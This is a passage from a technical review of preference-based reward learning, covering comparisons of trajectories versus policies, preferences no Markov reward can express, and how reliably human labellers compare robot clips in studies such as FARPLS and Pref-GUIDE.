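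If labellers never make mistakes, it can be impossible to recover how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. An error-free labeller always prefers a return of 10 to a return of 1, and would prefer 1.1 to 1 just as consistently. If A's best result were worth only 1.1, its expected return would be 0.92 and B would be the better policy, but she would give the same answers. So an algorithm that learns from single comparisons needs either labellers whose mistakes follow the assumed formula or trajectories varied enough to measure the gaps in another way.

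### Policies that beat each other in a circle

Win rates may also fail to produce any ranking. Suppose three policies each have three equally likely returns:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A return from A and a return from B can be paired in nine equally likely ways. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while A's 9 beats all three of B's returns, so A wins five times in nine. By the same count, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine.

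The labeller in this example is consistent, because she has a fixed score for each trajectory and always picks the higher one. The circle appears only when we add up her answers by policy. Bradley-Terry mistakes weaken the circle but don't remove it. With them, A beats B 50.3% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time, and C beats A 53% of the time. A ranking model with one ability score per policy can't reproduce these results, because it would have to place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

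The three policies have the same expected return. If A's best return were 90 instead of 9, A's average would rise to 32, but an error-free labeller's choices would produce the same win rates.

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) gives an example from the testing of AI agents in which wins and averages also conflict. Agent A completes all five tasks, taking 7.2 steps on average, and agent B completes four, taking 7.75. A looks better on both measures, but B is one step faster on every task that both complete, so B wins four tasks out of five. The conflict arises partly because the averages cover different tasks. A finished the fifth task in one step, which lowers its average, while B's failure on that task is left out of B's average. On the four shared tasks, A averages 8.75 steps to B's 7.75.

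Diaz concludes that B is better on most tasks and that the separate averages hide this. Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of their own example, treating the expected return as correct and the majority of wins as misleading. Which view is right depends on the purpose. If a failure in Diaz's example is as bad as spending more than five steps on the task, A does better on average over all five tasks. Someone who owns a tea robot for years has to clean up every spill, so the average should matter more to her than the number of trips on which her robot would have beaten another. But in a single race between two robots, the chance of winning is what matters.

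### What each answer reveals about the reward

Whether a labeller compares trajectories or policies also affects what an algorithm may conclude from her answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat every answer as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. If she prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, only reward functions with $R(\tau_1)\ge R(\tau_2)$ remain possible, which limits the rewards along those two paths. If she prefers policy $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, the constraint is $J(\pi_1)\ge J(\pi_2)$, where $J$ averages $R$ over all the paths a policy might take. They introduce policy comparison as a new kind of feedback, separate from the trajectory comparisons in earlier work.

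Suppose an algorithm wants to find out how bad the tea robot's owner considers a spill, measured in seconds of delay. The fast robot takes 40 seconds and spills one cup in four, and the careful robot takes 50 seconds and never spills. If the owner makes no mistakes, her answers imply the following:

| The owner prefers | A spill is as bad as |
|---|---|
| a clean fast trip to a careful trip | any delay (no information) |
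| a careful trip to a fast trip with a spill | more than 10 seconds |
| the careful policy to the fast policy | more than 40 seconds |

The last line follows because the careful policy takes ten extra seconds on every trip but prevents only a quarter of a spill per trip on average. Comparisons between single trips of these two robots could not establish this, however many there were, but comparisons that include trips with other delays could. If the owner prefers a clean trip of 100 seconds to a 40-second trip with a spill, a spill is worse than 60 seconds of delay. Variety among the trajectories can therefore make up for a labeller whose mistakes provide no information.

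An algorithm that confuses preferences between trajectories with preferences between policies can rule out the owner's true preferences. Suppose it shows the owner one spill-free trip by each robot, she prefers the faster trip, and the algorithm records a preference for the fast policy. It will conclude that a spill is less bad than 40 seconds of delay, when in the example a spill is as bad as 80 seconds of delay.

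To compare the policies correctly, however, the owner has to know how often each robot spills. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm uses recorded rollouts to estimate how often each policy visits each state, but it assumes that the preference between the policies is correct.

In their small experiment, a simulated person, Alice, assigns different values to three objects on a three-lane road. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback consistent with her values: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. It then estimates how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference in expected return is 0.39, but the feedback allows any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so it doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum possible error of 0.82.

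### Orderings that no Markov reward can express

So far, the labeller's preferences have come from a score that some reward function could produce. But some reasonable preferences don't fit any *Markov reward*, the usual kind of reward function, which scores each step using only the current state and action (and sometimes the next state).

Suppose a robot serves two guests in turn, and the host wants one guest to have tea and the other coffee, but doesn't mind which gets which. She prefers "tea, then coffee" to "tea, then tea". The first drink is the same in both, so coffee for the second guest must earn more reward than tea. She also prefers "coffee, then tea" to "coffee, then coffee", so tea for the second guest must earn more reward than coffee. No Markov reward can satisfy both conditions if the state records only which guest the robot is serving. A reward model fitted to equal numbers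 of these two answers would give tea and coffee the same score for the second guest, and would predict her choices no better than chance, even though her preferences are consistent.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such cases exist for orderings of both policies and trajectories. In one example, which has the same structure as the example of the two guests, an agent should take a different action in each of two states. In another, an agent on a grid should keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

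The problem with the guests disappears if the state also records what the first guest received, because the reward for the second drink can then depend on it. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), adding to the state also resolves Abel and colleagues' two-action example. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that some other ways of stating a goal can express this kind of ordering directly, including a *reward machine*, which tracks what has happened so far and changes the rewards accordingly. But a designer has to know what to record, and a labeller who only answers "left" or "right" doesn't say what she was tracking.

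Memory doesn't help when a preference concerns situations that never occur. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent can never reach. Someone who reads both policies might well prefer the one with the more sensible instruction for that state. No reward can reproduce that preference, because the two policies behave identically.

A limit on how often something may go wrong causes a different difficulty. Suppose an owner wants the fastest robot that spills on at most 10% of trips. Robot P takes 50 seconds and spills on 10% of trips. Robot Q takes 40 seconds but spills on 20%, so she chooses P. Now suppose a third robot, which takes 60 seconds and never spills, makes half of the trips, and either P or Q makes the rest. The combination with P averages 55 seconds and spills on 5% of trips. The combination with Q averages 50 seconds and spills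 on 10%. Both are within the limit, so she prefers the one with Q because it is faster.

No expected return can behave like this, because mixing the same trips into both options in the same proportion can't reverse the order of their averages. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that goals with such limits can break one of the basic rules of expected utility. A single trip also can't show whether the limit is met, since "at most one spill in ten" describes a policy, not a trajectory.

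Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible goals are in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Randomly drawn goals may be stranger than the ones people have, so these results are weak evidence of how often real labellers have goals that a Markov reward can't express.

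The check can be done efficiently with a *linear program*, a standard method for solving many inequalities at once, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But it needs a complete description of a finite environment and of the desired ordering, and preference-based learning usually starts without either. Abel and colleagues also show that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

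### Is a batch harder to judge than a single trajectory?

Showing people batches of trajectories is the most direct way to bring their answers closer to expected return. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a batch "should not be essentially harder" than judging a single trajectory if the batches aren't unbearably large. They describe people watching several drone flights per policy and judging the success rate or stability, but they offer no data from human labellers.

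Batches take longer to watch. If each rollout lasted forty seconds, like the tea robot's trips, watching two batches of 22 for a single answer would take 29 minutes. Establishing a 90% win rate takes 12 answers by the Hoeffding calculation used earlier for tournaments, which would mean almost six hours of watching.

The labeller also has to combine the rollouts she sees into one judgment, and Zhang and colleagues assume that she does this by comparing the two policies' averages. In their example, she would see about two excellent rollouts and twenty slightly worse than B's, and would have to notice that the excellent ones outweigh the others.

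The labeller might instead count how many one-to-one comparisons between clips each group wins. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) assume roughly this in the mathematical analysis in *Promptable Behaviors*, where people prefer a group if it wins more than a certain share of these comparisons, for example two thirds. This rule would make the error worse in Zhang and colleagues' example, because a labeller shown 22 rollouts of each policy would choose B about 99.9% of the time. Whether larger batches help or harm therefore depends on how people combine clips, at least for policies with lopsided results.

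Hwang and colleagues also tested group comparisons with people. A simulated robot searched houses for an object, with adjustable weights on five goals, including speed, safety and thorough exploration. People compared either single trajectories or small groups of trajectories generated with the same weights. The program used their choices to estimate the right weights for scenarios such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. Participants evaluated the estimated weights by reading a scenario and choosing between a trajectory produced for it and one produced for a different scenario.

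| | 50 pairs of single trajectories | 25 pairs of groups of two | 10 pairs of groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories shown in total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Similarity to experts' weights (1 = same proportions) | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Participants chose the intended trajectory | 55% | 65% | 59% |

For the same number of trajectories, groups of two did best. Hwang and colleagues report a 17.8% improvement over single pairs. That figure is relative; the difference is about ten percentage points, and random choice would score 50%. With single trajectories, reaching a similarity of 0.90 took 500 comparisons.

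Part of the groups' advantage may come from how the program used the answers. For single pairs, it looked for the weights that made the answers most probable. For groups, each answer also ruled out a whole region of possible weights. The single pairs also did suspiciously badly. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model examples for the same task, in which the most important goal typically has a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. If the experts' weights looked like that, ignoring all the answers and weighting the five goals equally would give a similarity of about 0.71, twice what the 50 comparisons achieved. This suggests a problem with the fitting and not just with people's judgements.

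The study also doesn't show that groups are easier to judge. Hwang and colleagues say that groups reduce labelling effort, but they measure effort by the number of answers, and one answer about two groups of five involves ten trajectories. Kompatscher and colleagues' participants found ordinary pairs easier to use than groups. However, the groups in that study contained similar behaviours instead of repeated runs of one policy, so participants didn't have to estimate a policy's average.

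## How reliable are people's comparisons of trajectories?

A labeller may misjudge two trips of the tea robot because she looked away when the cup tipped, because the trips were almost equally good, or because she misunderstood what to look for. If she looked away, she will probably answer differently when she sees the pair again, but if she misunderstood the task, she may give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers therefore need more than one measure of reliability.

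### Four measures

- *Accuracy* is the share of answers that match a known correct answer. This is usually the clip with the higher return under a reward function that the researchers have but the learning algorithm doesn't see.
- *Agreement* is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same clip.
- *Consistency* is the share of repeated pairs on which one labeller gives the same answer as before.
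- *Freedom from cycles* concerns sets of three clips. A labeller's answers form a cycle if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Accuracy is the most direct measure, but it requires a reward function, and people mostly use preference-based learning when they don't have one. The reward may also be a poor standard for judging people's comparisons. In the simulated robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, the original rewards penalised large forces in the robot's joints. The researchers removed these penalties because people can't see the forces in a video. Cao and colleagues collected comparisons from five volunteers, and in some comparisons most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, even though the interface displayed both returns.

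The other three measures don't need a reward function, but they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes every time. If the tea drips down the side of the cup that faces away from the camera, ten labellers can agree about every trip and all be wrong. A labeller who thinks she is supposed to pick the slower robot can score 100% for consistency and produce no cycles, but have an accuracy of zero.

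### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose two labellers each judge 80% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because there are only two possible answers, they choose the same clip when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of pairs. The same calculation gives how often one labeller who judges each pair twice will repeat her answer, if her mistakes on the two occasions are independent.

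If two labellers each judge correctly with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The table extends this to three labellers and to cycles, with the derivation two sections later.

| Accuracy of each answer | Two labellers agree | Three labellers all agree | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 52% | 28% | 24% |
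| 70% | 58% | 37% | 21% |
| 80% | 68% | 52% | 16% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 9% |
| 95% | 91% | 86% | 5% |

Real labellers don't make their mistakes independently, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose everyone is right about the easier half of the pairs and 60% accurate on the rest. Average accuracy is still 80%, but agreement rises to 76%. With two labellers who are each 80% accurate, agreement can range from 60%, if they never misjudge the same pair, to 100%, if they misjudge exactly the same pairs. Calculating accuracy from agreement with the formula above therefore relies on the assumption that labellers' errors are independent.

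Even without that assumption, disagreement limits how accurate people can be on average. When two people choose different clips and one clip really is better, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 32% of pairs, their average error rate is at least 16%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both people can choose the worse clip.

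### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so an agreement of 68% is less impressive than it sounds. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers answered at random but kept their usual mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If each labeller chooses the left clip half the time, $p_e$ is 50% and an agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0.36.

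We can rescale accuracy in the same way, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 80% then becomes 0.6, and two independent labellers with that accuracy have a kappa of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Agreement looks much worse than accuracy because both people's mistakes count against it.

The correction for chance agreement matters even more when labellers can answer "equal". Suppose two labellers each answer "equal" for 80% of pairs, prefer the first clip for 10% and prefer the second for 10%. They would agree on 66% of pairs by chance (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), so an observed agreement of 68% would give a kappa of only 0.06.

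### Counting cycles

Three clips form three pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are eight combinations of answers. Six of them put the clips in order, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. Someone who answers at random gives each combination equally often, so they make a cycle in 2/8 = 25% of triples.

Now suppose the correct order is A, B, C. A cycle arises in one direction if the labeller misjudges only the pair of A and C, and in the other direction if that is the only pair she gets right. With accuracy $p$ on every pair, the probability of a cycle is

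$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

Suppose a labeller compares every pair among three clips, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. If she is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent, her answers will form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 16% of the time. In practice, the best and worst clips are easier to tell apart than neighbours in the ranking. If she is right about A and C 95% of the time, and still 80% on the other two pairs, the cycle rate falls to 7%. A low cycle rate may therefore mean only that the clips were far apart in quality.

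A single cycle doesn't prove that a person's preferences are circular, because three equally good clips would produce one in a quarter of cases. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the same three pairs several times. A stable cycle is possible if, for example, a labeller chooses whichever trip is better on at least two of speed, spills and smoothness:

| | Speed | Spills | Smoothness |
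|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A | best | middle | worst |
| Trip B | worst | best | middle |
| Trip C | middle | worst | best |

B beats A on spills and smoothness, C beats B on speed and smoothness, and A beats C on speed and spills. She could repeat these answers without making a mistake, but no learned reward that gives each trip one score could reproduce all three. This differs from the circle of policies described earlier, which appeared even though the labeller had a fixed score for every trajectory.

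### How often do people contradict a known reward?

Kompatscher and colleagues had ten people with experience of reinforcement learning judge clips of the simulated hopping robot by a fixed rule, then checked the recorded preferences against the task's true reward. They found that 12.8% of the preferences were wrong with ordinary pairs and 10.8% with the group interface.

So people who knew the field, had a clear rule and had trained for half an hour still got about one answer in eight wrong. If two such people made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 78% of pairs. Some of the mistakes may have come from the scoring, however, because an answer that followed the rule was counted as wrong whenever the true reward ranked the two clips differently.

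The difference between the two interfaces is small, and Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test for it. They attribute it to averaging. A person who overrates one clip may underrate the next, so her impression of a group should be more accurate than her impression of a single clip. In theory, averaging could have a large effect. If she judges 80% of single pairs correctly and her errors on each clip are independent, she would judge about 95% of comparisons between groups of four correctly, given the same average difference.

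The observed gain of two percentage points is much smaller than that, perhaps partly because the program stores each judgement about two groups as several pairs. Even if the labeller correctly picks the better group, one of its clips may be worse than the clip it is paired with, and that pair then counts as a mistake. A wrong group judgement can also produce several wrong pairs. In addition, participants chose about a third of the group comparisons themselves, so they may have picked easier ones.

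### Human answers and scripted answers in 2017

Christiano and colleagues evaluated their labellers by training some agents on people's answers and others on the answers of a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward, then comparing how well the agents performed. They did not report how many individual answers people got right.

On the simulated robotics tasks, agents learned from 700 human answers or from 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted ones. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted answers to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Atari games, 5,500 human answers usually worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted answers. Often they matched the results from 3,300 scripted answers, which is 40% fewer.

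Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall in the Atari games. People may have made errors, different contractors working on the same agent may have answered inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their answers on a narrow range of situations. Only the first two reasons concern the reliability of judgements. Even a contractor who makes no errors could teach an agent less than a program that answers at a steady pace, if she answers most of her queries in one sitting.

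In two tasks, human answers worked better than scripted ones. Contractors judging a simulated four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. In the racing game Enduro, the agent earns points by passing other cars but rarely passes one while it is still exploring at random. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent got useful guidance earlier. Some of those answers would have counted as mistakes when measured against the game's own score.

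These results are rough. Each curve for human answers comes from a single training run, while the curves for scripted answers average three or five runs. One of the researchers labelled two of the eight robotics tasks because time was short. The experiment showed that people's answers were good enough to train agents, which was the main question in 2017, but its results can't be converted into an error rate for those answers.

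### Ten labellers and a robot arm

Taranovic and colleagues also used the performance of trained policies as their test. The table compares the success rates reported earlier, from policies that each learned from one labeller's 50 answers, with those of policies that learned from 50 answers given by a program.

| Task | Source of answers | Imitation only | PAWS, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | people | 45% | 56%, 57% |
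| Pressing a button | program | 69% | 80%, 82% |
| Opening a door | people | 74% | 82%, 86% |
| Opening a door | program | 48% | 65%, 70% |

Imitation doesn't use anyone's preferences, so its success rates within a task probably differ because the recordings differ. The gain over imitation is therefore a fairer comparison than the final success rate. On the button task, people's answers added 12 to 13 percentage points and the program's answers added 11 to 13. On the door task, people's answers added 9 to 12 points and the program's added 17 to 22, but the policies trained on people's answers started closer to the maximum.

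On the button task, the ten policies trained on people's answers varied about as much as the ten trained on the program's answers, and on the door task they varied less. If some labellers had been much less reliable than others, the policies trained on people's answers would probably have varied more. This is only indirect evidence, since the random elements of training may hide differences between labellers.

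With the same human answers, three of the five other preference-learning methods succeeded on the door task 55% to 64% of the time, less often than imitation. People's mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because three of the five also did worse than imitation when the program supplied the answers. Fifty answers were probably too few for those methods.

### Do labellers agree with one another?

Wang and colleagues had three people judge the same 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two simulated settings. The annotators didn't know which policies they were watching, and the researchers randomised the order of the videos. All three annotators chose the same video in 78.5% of pairs from the standard benchmark and 80% of pairs from the simulation matched to the team's real robot. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time.

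When three annotators choose between two videos and aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. The average agreement between two annotators was therefore 78.5% + 21.5%/3 = 86% in the benchmark and 87% in the other setting. Correcting for chance gives about 0.71 and 0.73.

The rate of unanimity depends partly on which videos were paired. In about a third of the pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, and those pairs were presumably easy to judge. If the annotators were unanimous on all of them, they were unanimous on only 68% to 70% of the other pairs, in which both robots succeeded or both failed. The annotators also had four criteria to follow: smooth movement, continuity, completion of the task and control of force. People who have to decide for themselves what makes a good trajectory might well agree less often.

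On average, annotators chose the same video as the majority about 93% of the time, slightly more often than the vision-language models did even in their better setting. But the majority included each annotator's own vote, which raises the human figure.

Other studies describe agreement without giving a rate. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five labellers mostly preferred the same groups of policies for simulated robot hands. Each labeller saw a separate random sample of trajectory pairs, so differences between labellers may reflect which pairs they saw rather than how they judged them.

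*Uni-RLHF* (2024) expanded data collection by having crowdworkers label large sets of recordings, which other researchers can reuse. The platform supports several kinds of feedback, but its large experiments used only comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't analyse human irrationality in depth. Larger datasets make such an analysis easier, because many people can judge the same pair, but the number of answers alone doesn't measure their quality.

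### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Two people may disagree about which trajectory is better because they want different things. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), people compared trajectories from a simulated driving task and from a task where a robot tossed a ball towards baskets. The driving preferences the algorithm learned were very similar across users, since most people have much the same idea of normal driving. For tossing, the users fell into four groups. One group's preferences resembled another's but were much less certain, because its members didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets.

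If a researcher treated the majority's answers on the tossing task as correct, she would wrongly count many answers as errors. She could avoid this by measuring each person's consistency separately from the differences between people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to individual users, takes this approach. Participants see a scene and select one or more suitable actions for the robot. The benchmark repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and uses the stability of each participant's answers to estimate the quality of their annotations. It doesn't count differences between participants as annotation errors.

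When they combine answers, they also weight each participant's by her stability, which reduces the influence of careless answers. However, a participant who thinks hard and changes her mind gets less weight than one who always follows a crude rule.

### Asking the same question twice

Few studies appear to have measured how consistently people compare videos of robot trajectories. A limited search found one, *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), a study of a new interface for labellers. Its 42 participants compared videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs and, without being told, saw ten of them again. Half of the participants used a plain interface with two videos side by side, and the other half used the FARPLS interface, which also provides information about each trajectory.

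When participants using the plain interface saw a pair again within a session of at most two hours, they gave the same answer 79% of the time. Participants using FARPLS did so 89% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

If each pair had a correct answer, then whenever a participant changed her answer, one of the two was wrong. Average accuracy on the repeated pairs was therefore at most 89.5% with the plain interface and 94.5% with FARPLS. If mistakes were independent between viewings, the earlier formula gives accuracies of 88% and 94%. The 88% is close to the 87% that Kompatscher and colleagues found for ordinary pairs, but the tasks and participants were so different that this may be a coincidence.

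Some participants might have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Each repeated pair was chosen from all the pairs the person had already judged, so the person had first seen the first repeated pair at most about fifteen pairs earlier.

Consistency varied between people, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in the plain group. Most of this variation could be luck, because someone who repeats her answer 79% of the time in the long run will typically score about 13 points above or below that on a test of ten pairs. Ten repeats per person are enough to compare two groups of 21, but not to identify which individuals are unreliable.

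Researchers could also count cycles in the same data. The study drew its pairs from 30 trajectories, and a random selection of 105 of the 435 possible pairs contains about 56 triples of trajectories in which all three pairs are compared. A participant who answered at random would produce about 14 cycles, and one who was right 88% of the time would produce about six. The study's only objective measures were consistency and labelling time. Comparing cycle counts with these measures would show whether people who often change their answers also produce many cycles.

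### Why answers change

An inconsistent answer can be a sign of learning. Before building the interface, Lyu and colleagues had twelve people compare 36 pairs each and explain how they decided. One participant first thought the robot must not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick it up again. Then he saw a robot knock the can down and grab it anyway, so he gave collisions less importance. If he had judged an early pair again at the end, he might have changed his answer for a good reason.

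Several other participants said they knew too little about the robot at the start to form criteria that would cover later videos. A designer could address this by showing varied examples before recording any answers. FARPLS similarly presents pairs with large differences first, so that labellers can learn what the robot can do.

People don't seem to notice how often they change their answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants with the plain interface rated their confidence at 4.8 on average and those with FARPLS at 5.3, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident. When asked whether they might have overlooked important details, both groups answered near the middle of the scale.

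### Is it easier to compare than to score?

A labeller could score each clip instead of comparing two. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks. They reported this as an observation, without figures.

Comparisons can be more reliable than scores when a person's standards change. Suppose the tea robot's owner becomes stricter over an afternoon and gives every trip two points fewer than she would have in the morning. Her morning and afternoon scores can no longer be compared directly. But if she compares two trips in the afternoon, both lose two points and her choice stays the same. Comparing doesn't help if the *relative* importance of her criteria changes, for example if she starts to care more about spills and less about speed.

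Comparisons can also be better for the algorithm, whether or not they are easier for people. Christiano and colleagues tested this by having a program supply the exact total reward of each clip instead of a choice between two. On the robotics tasks, agents learned much better from the choices, even though the scores contained no human error. This is probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the scores hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither format was consistently better. So an agent may learn more from human comparisons than from human scores even if people are no better at comparing than at scoring.

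The most extensive evidence that scores can be unstable comes from *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which used recordings of 50 people who had watched agents learn three visual games: bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide and seek. Each person spent five minutes on bowling and ten on each of the other games, continuously giving the agent feedback from −1 to 1 as it played.

Ji and Chen tested whether similar behaviour received similar scores, using a neural network to measure how alike three-image sequences were. For each person and game, they plotted the sequences as points, with similar ones close together, and coloured them by score. Neighbouring points often had very different colours, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen also picked eight sequences per game from one participant and compared each by eye with the most similar sequence from a different time. Some pairs looked nearly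 identical but had received very different scores.

Ji and Chen attribute this to people expecting more as the agent improves. Early on, people reward the agent for exploring at all, but later they penalise the same behaviour because they expect the agent to head for the treasure. Raising the standard in this way would be reasonable for encouraging a learner, but it is a problem for an algorithm that treats each score as a fixed property of the behaviour.

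Other explanations are possible. Three images may not show everything the person was reacting to, such as whether the agent had already searched this part of the map. Someone who gives feedback in real time may still be responding to what happened a second earlier. Ji and Chen present maps and examples rather than a measure such as kappa, so their study doesn't show how inconsistent the scores were overall.

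### What Pref-GUIDE says about comparisons

Ji and Chen created the comparisons in this study from the scores afterwards; no participant compared two clips. They took ten consecutive sequences, covering five seconds of play, and formed all 45 possible pairs. The program counted the higher-scoring sequence in each pair as preferred, or recorded a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the range. Ji and Chen used such a short period on the assumption that a person's standards hardly change in five seconds.

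Ji and Chen then trained agents on these pairs and compared them with agents trained to predict the scores directly. Training on pairs from the 15 participants who did best on tests of cognitive ability produced better agents in all three games. Training on pairs from all 50 participants produced slightly worse agents in the treasure hunt. The best results came from training a separate reward model for each person and having the 50 models vote on every pair.

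These results suggest that scores given close together in time are more useful than scores given minutes apart. They don't show how reliably the same people would have compared two clips side by side. Participants would then have had time to replay the clips, but they would also have had to compare behaviour from different stages of training.

Scores can also be stable. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored samples of a robot's behaviour, including 200 that each of them scored twice. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts close scores as partial agreement. For one of the two questions, each person's agreement with their own earlier scores was "almost perfect" (usually a kappa above 0.8). Agreement between different people was mostly "substantial" (usually 0.6 to 0.8).

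Both kinds of agreement were lower for the other question. The researchers think this may be because people have different ideas of how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. These participants scored separate samples instead of watching an agent improve, so they had less reason to change their standards.

For comparison, the 79% consistency in the plain FARPLS group corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. The people who gave scores weren't necessarily more reliable. If a labeller's scores for the tea robot vary by about one point each time, she will score a trip worth 7 as a 6, 7 or 8, which counts as good agreement on a ten-point scale. But if she compares that trip with one worth 7.2, she will choose the worse one almost half the time. Comparing similar clips is a harder test than scoring them, so percentages from the two formats are comparable only if the same people judged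 the same clips in both.

### Similar clips

In the example above, a labeller whose scores vary by one point would pick the better trip 56% of the time when the trips are worth 7 and 7.2, 76% when they are worth 7 and 8, and 98% when they are worth 7 and 10. An accuracy or agreement rate therefore depends on the chosen pairs as much as on the labellers. An algorithm that selects pairs whose outcome it can't predict may well choose harder pairs, making the same people look less reliable than they would on random pairs.

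The direct way to measure this is to sort pairs by the difference in reward and count errors at each level. *S-EPOA* (2024), a method designed for segments that people can hardly tell apart, collected labels for 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each difference in reward. But the researchers did the labelling themselves and knew the tasks well, so ordinary labellers might find the same pairs harder. Their instructions also included tie-breakers. If two running robots moved at a similar speed, for example, the labeller was to choose the one that had travelled further.

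Clips can also be hard to compare when they are very different. In the tossing task described above, people could see that the ball had dropped between the baskets, but they didn't know whether that was better or worse than another kind of miss, so watching more carefully wouldn't have helped.

### Fatigue

Participants in Lyu and colleagues' interviews said they had trouble staying focused when there were many pairs to compare. The researchers concluded that fatigue may lower the quality of labels, but didn't measure whether it did. In the main study, people spent less time on each pair as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as growing familiarity with the task, though tired people may also speed up because they're paying less attention.

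Separating these explanations would require comparing consistency early and late in a session. The study included one repeated pair after each of its ten stages, but that gives only 21 answers per stage in each group. With so few answers, a fall in consistency from 79% to 70% could not be distinguished from chance.

### Expertise

There is little direct evidence of how expertise affects the reliability of comparisons. Kompatscher and colleagues tested only people with experience of reinforcement learning, so they report no error rate for beginners. Most of Lyu and colleagues' participants knew little about robotics, and the study had no expert group for comparison.

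Ji and Chen compared people with different cognitive test scores, not different levels of expertise. Agents trained on feedback from the 15 best performers generally did better than agents trained on feedback from all 50 people. Yet when the 50 reward models voted on pairs, the models of the 15 lowest performers were on the winning side about as often as the others. They made up 30% of the models and cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes, depending on the game. The models of weaker performers may therefore have been less accurate on details but captured the same broad differences. But the votes came from models trained on feedback given as scores, so they only hint at how people would compare clips.

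### The interface

The effect of the interface is better documented. FARPLS, the interface built by Lyu and colleagues, raised consistency by ten percentage points. It marks important moments in each video, such as collisions, and shows how unusual a trajectory is in features such as speed or distance from the table edge. It also chooses the order of the pairs, suggests a break when a labeller answers a repeated pair differently, and encourages her when she answers consistently. The study tested these changes together, so it can't show which of them helped.

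Participants also spent longer on each pair with FARPLS, an average of 16 seconds compared with 12 in the plain interface, so some of the improvement may come from looking longer. They didn't find the work more mentally demanding, and they rated it as less boring. In the time it takes to collect 100 answers with FARPLS, a designer could collect about 139 with the plain interface.

The length of the clips also matters. Christiano and colleagues noticed that with very short clips, people needed some time just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time per judgement grew roughly linearly with clip length, so they chose the shortest clips for which this was true. But in the Atari game Q*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

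## What are people judging when they prefer one trajectory?

When a labeller prefers the trajectory with the lower return, she may have made a mistake, or she may have judged the trajectories by something other than return. An accuracy figure counts both as errors, but they affect the algorithm very differently. Careless mistakes tend to average out over many answers, while a criterion that the algorithm models incorrectly biases every answer in the same direction.

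Most algorithms assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Experiments since 2022 suggest that people also consider how well the robot could have done from where it started, and what it can still achieve after the clip ends.

### Partial return and regret

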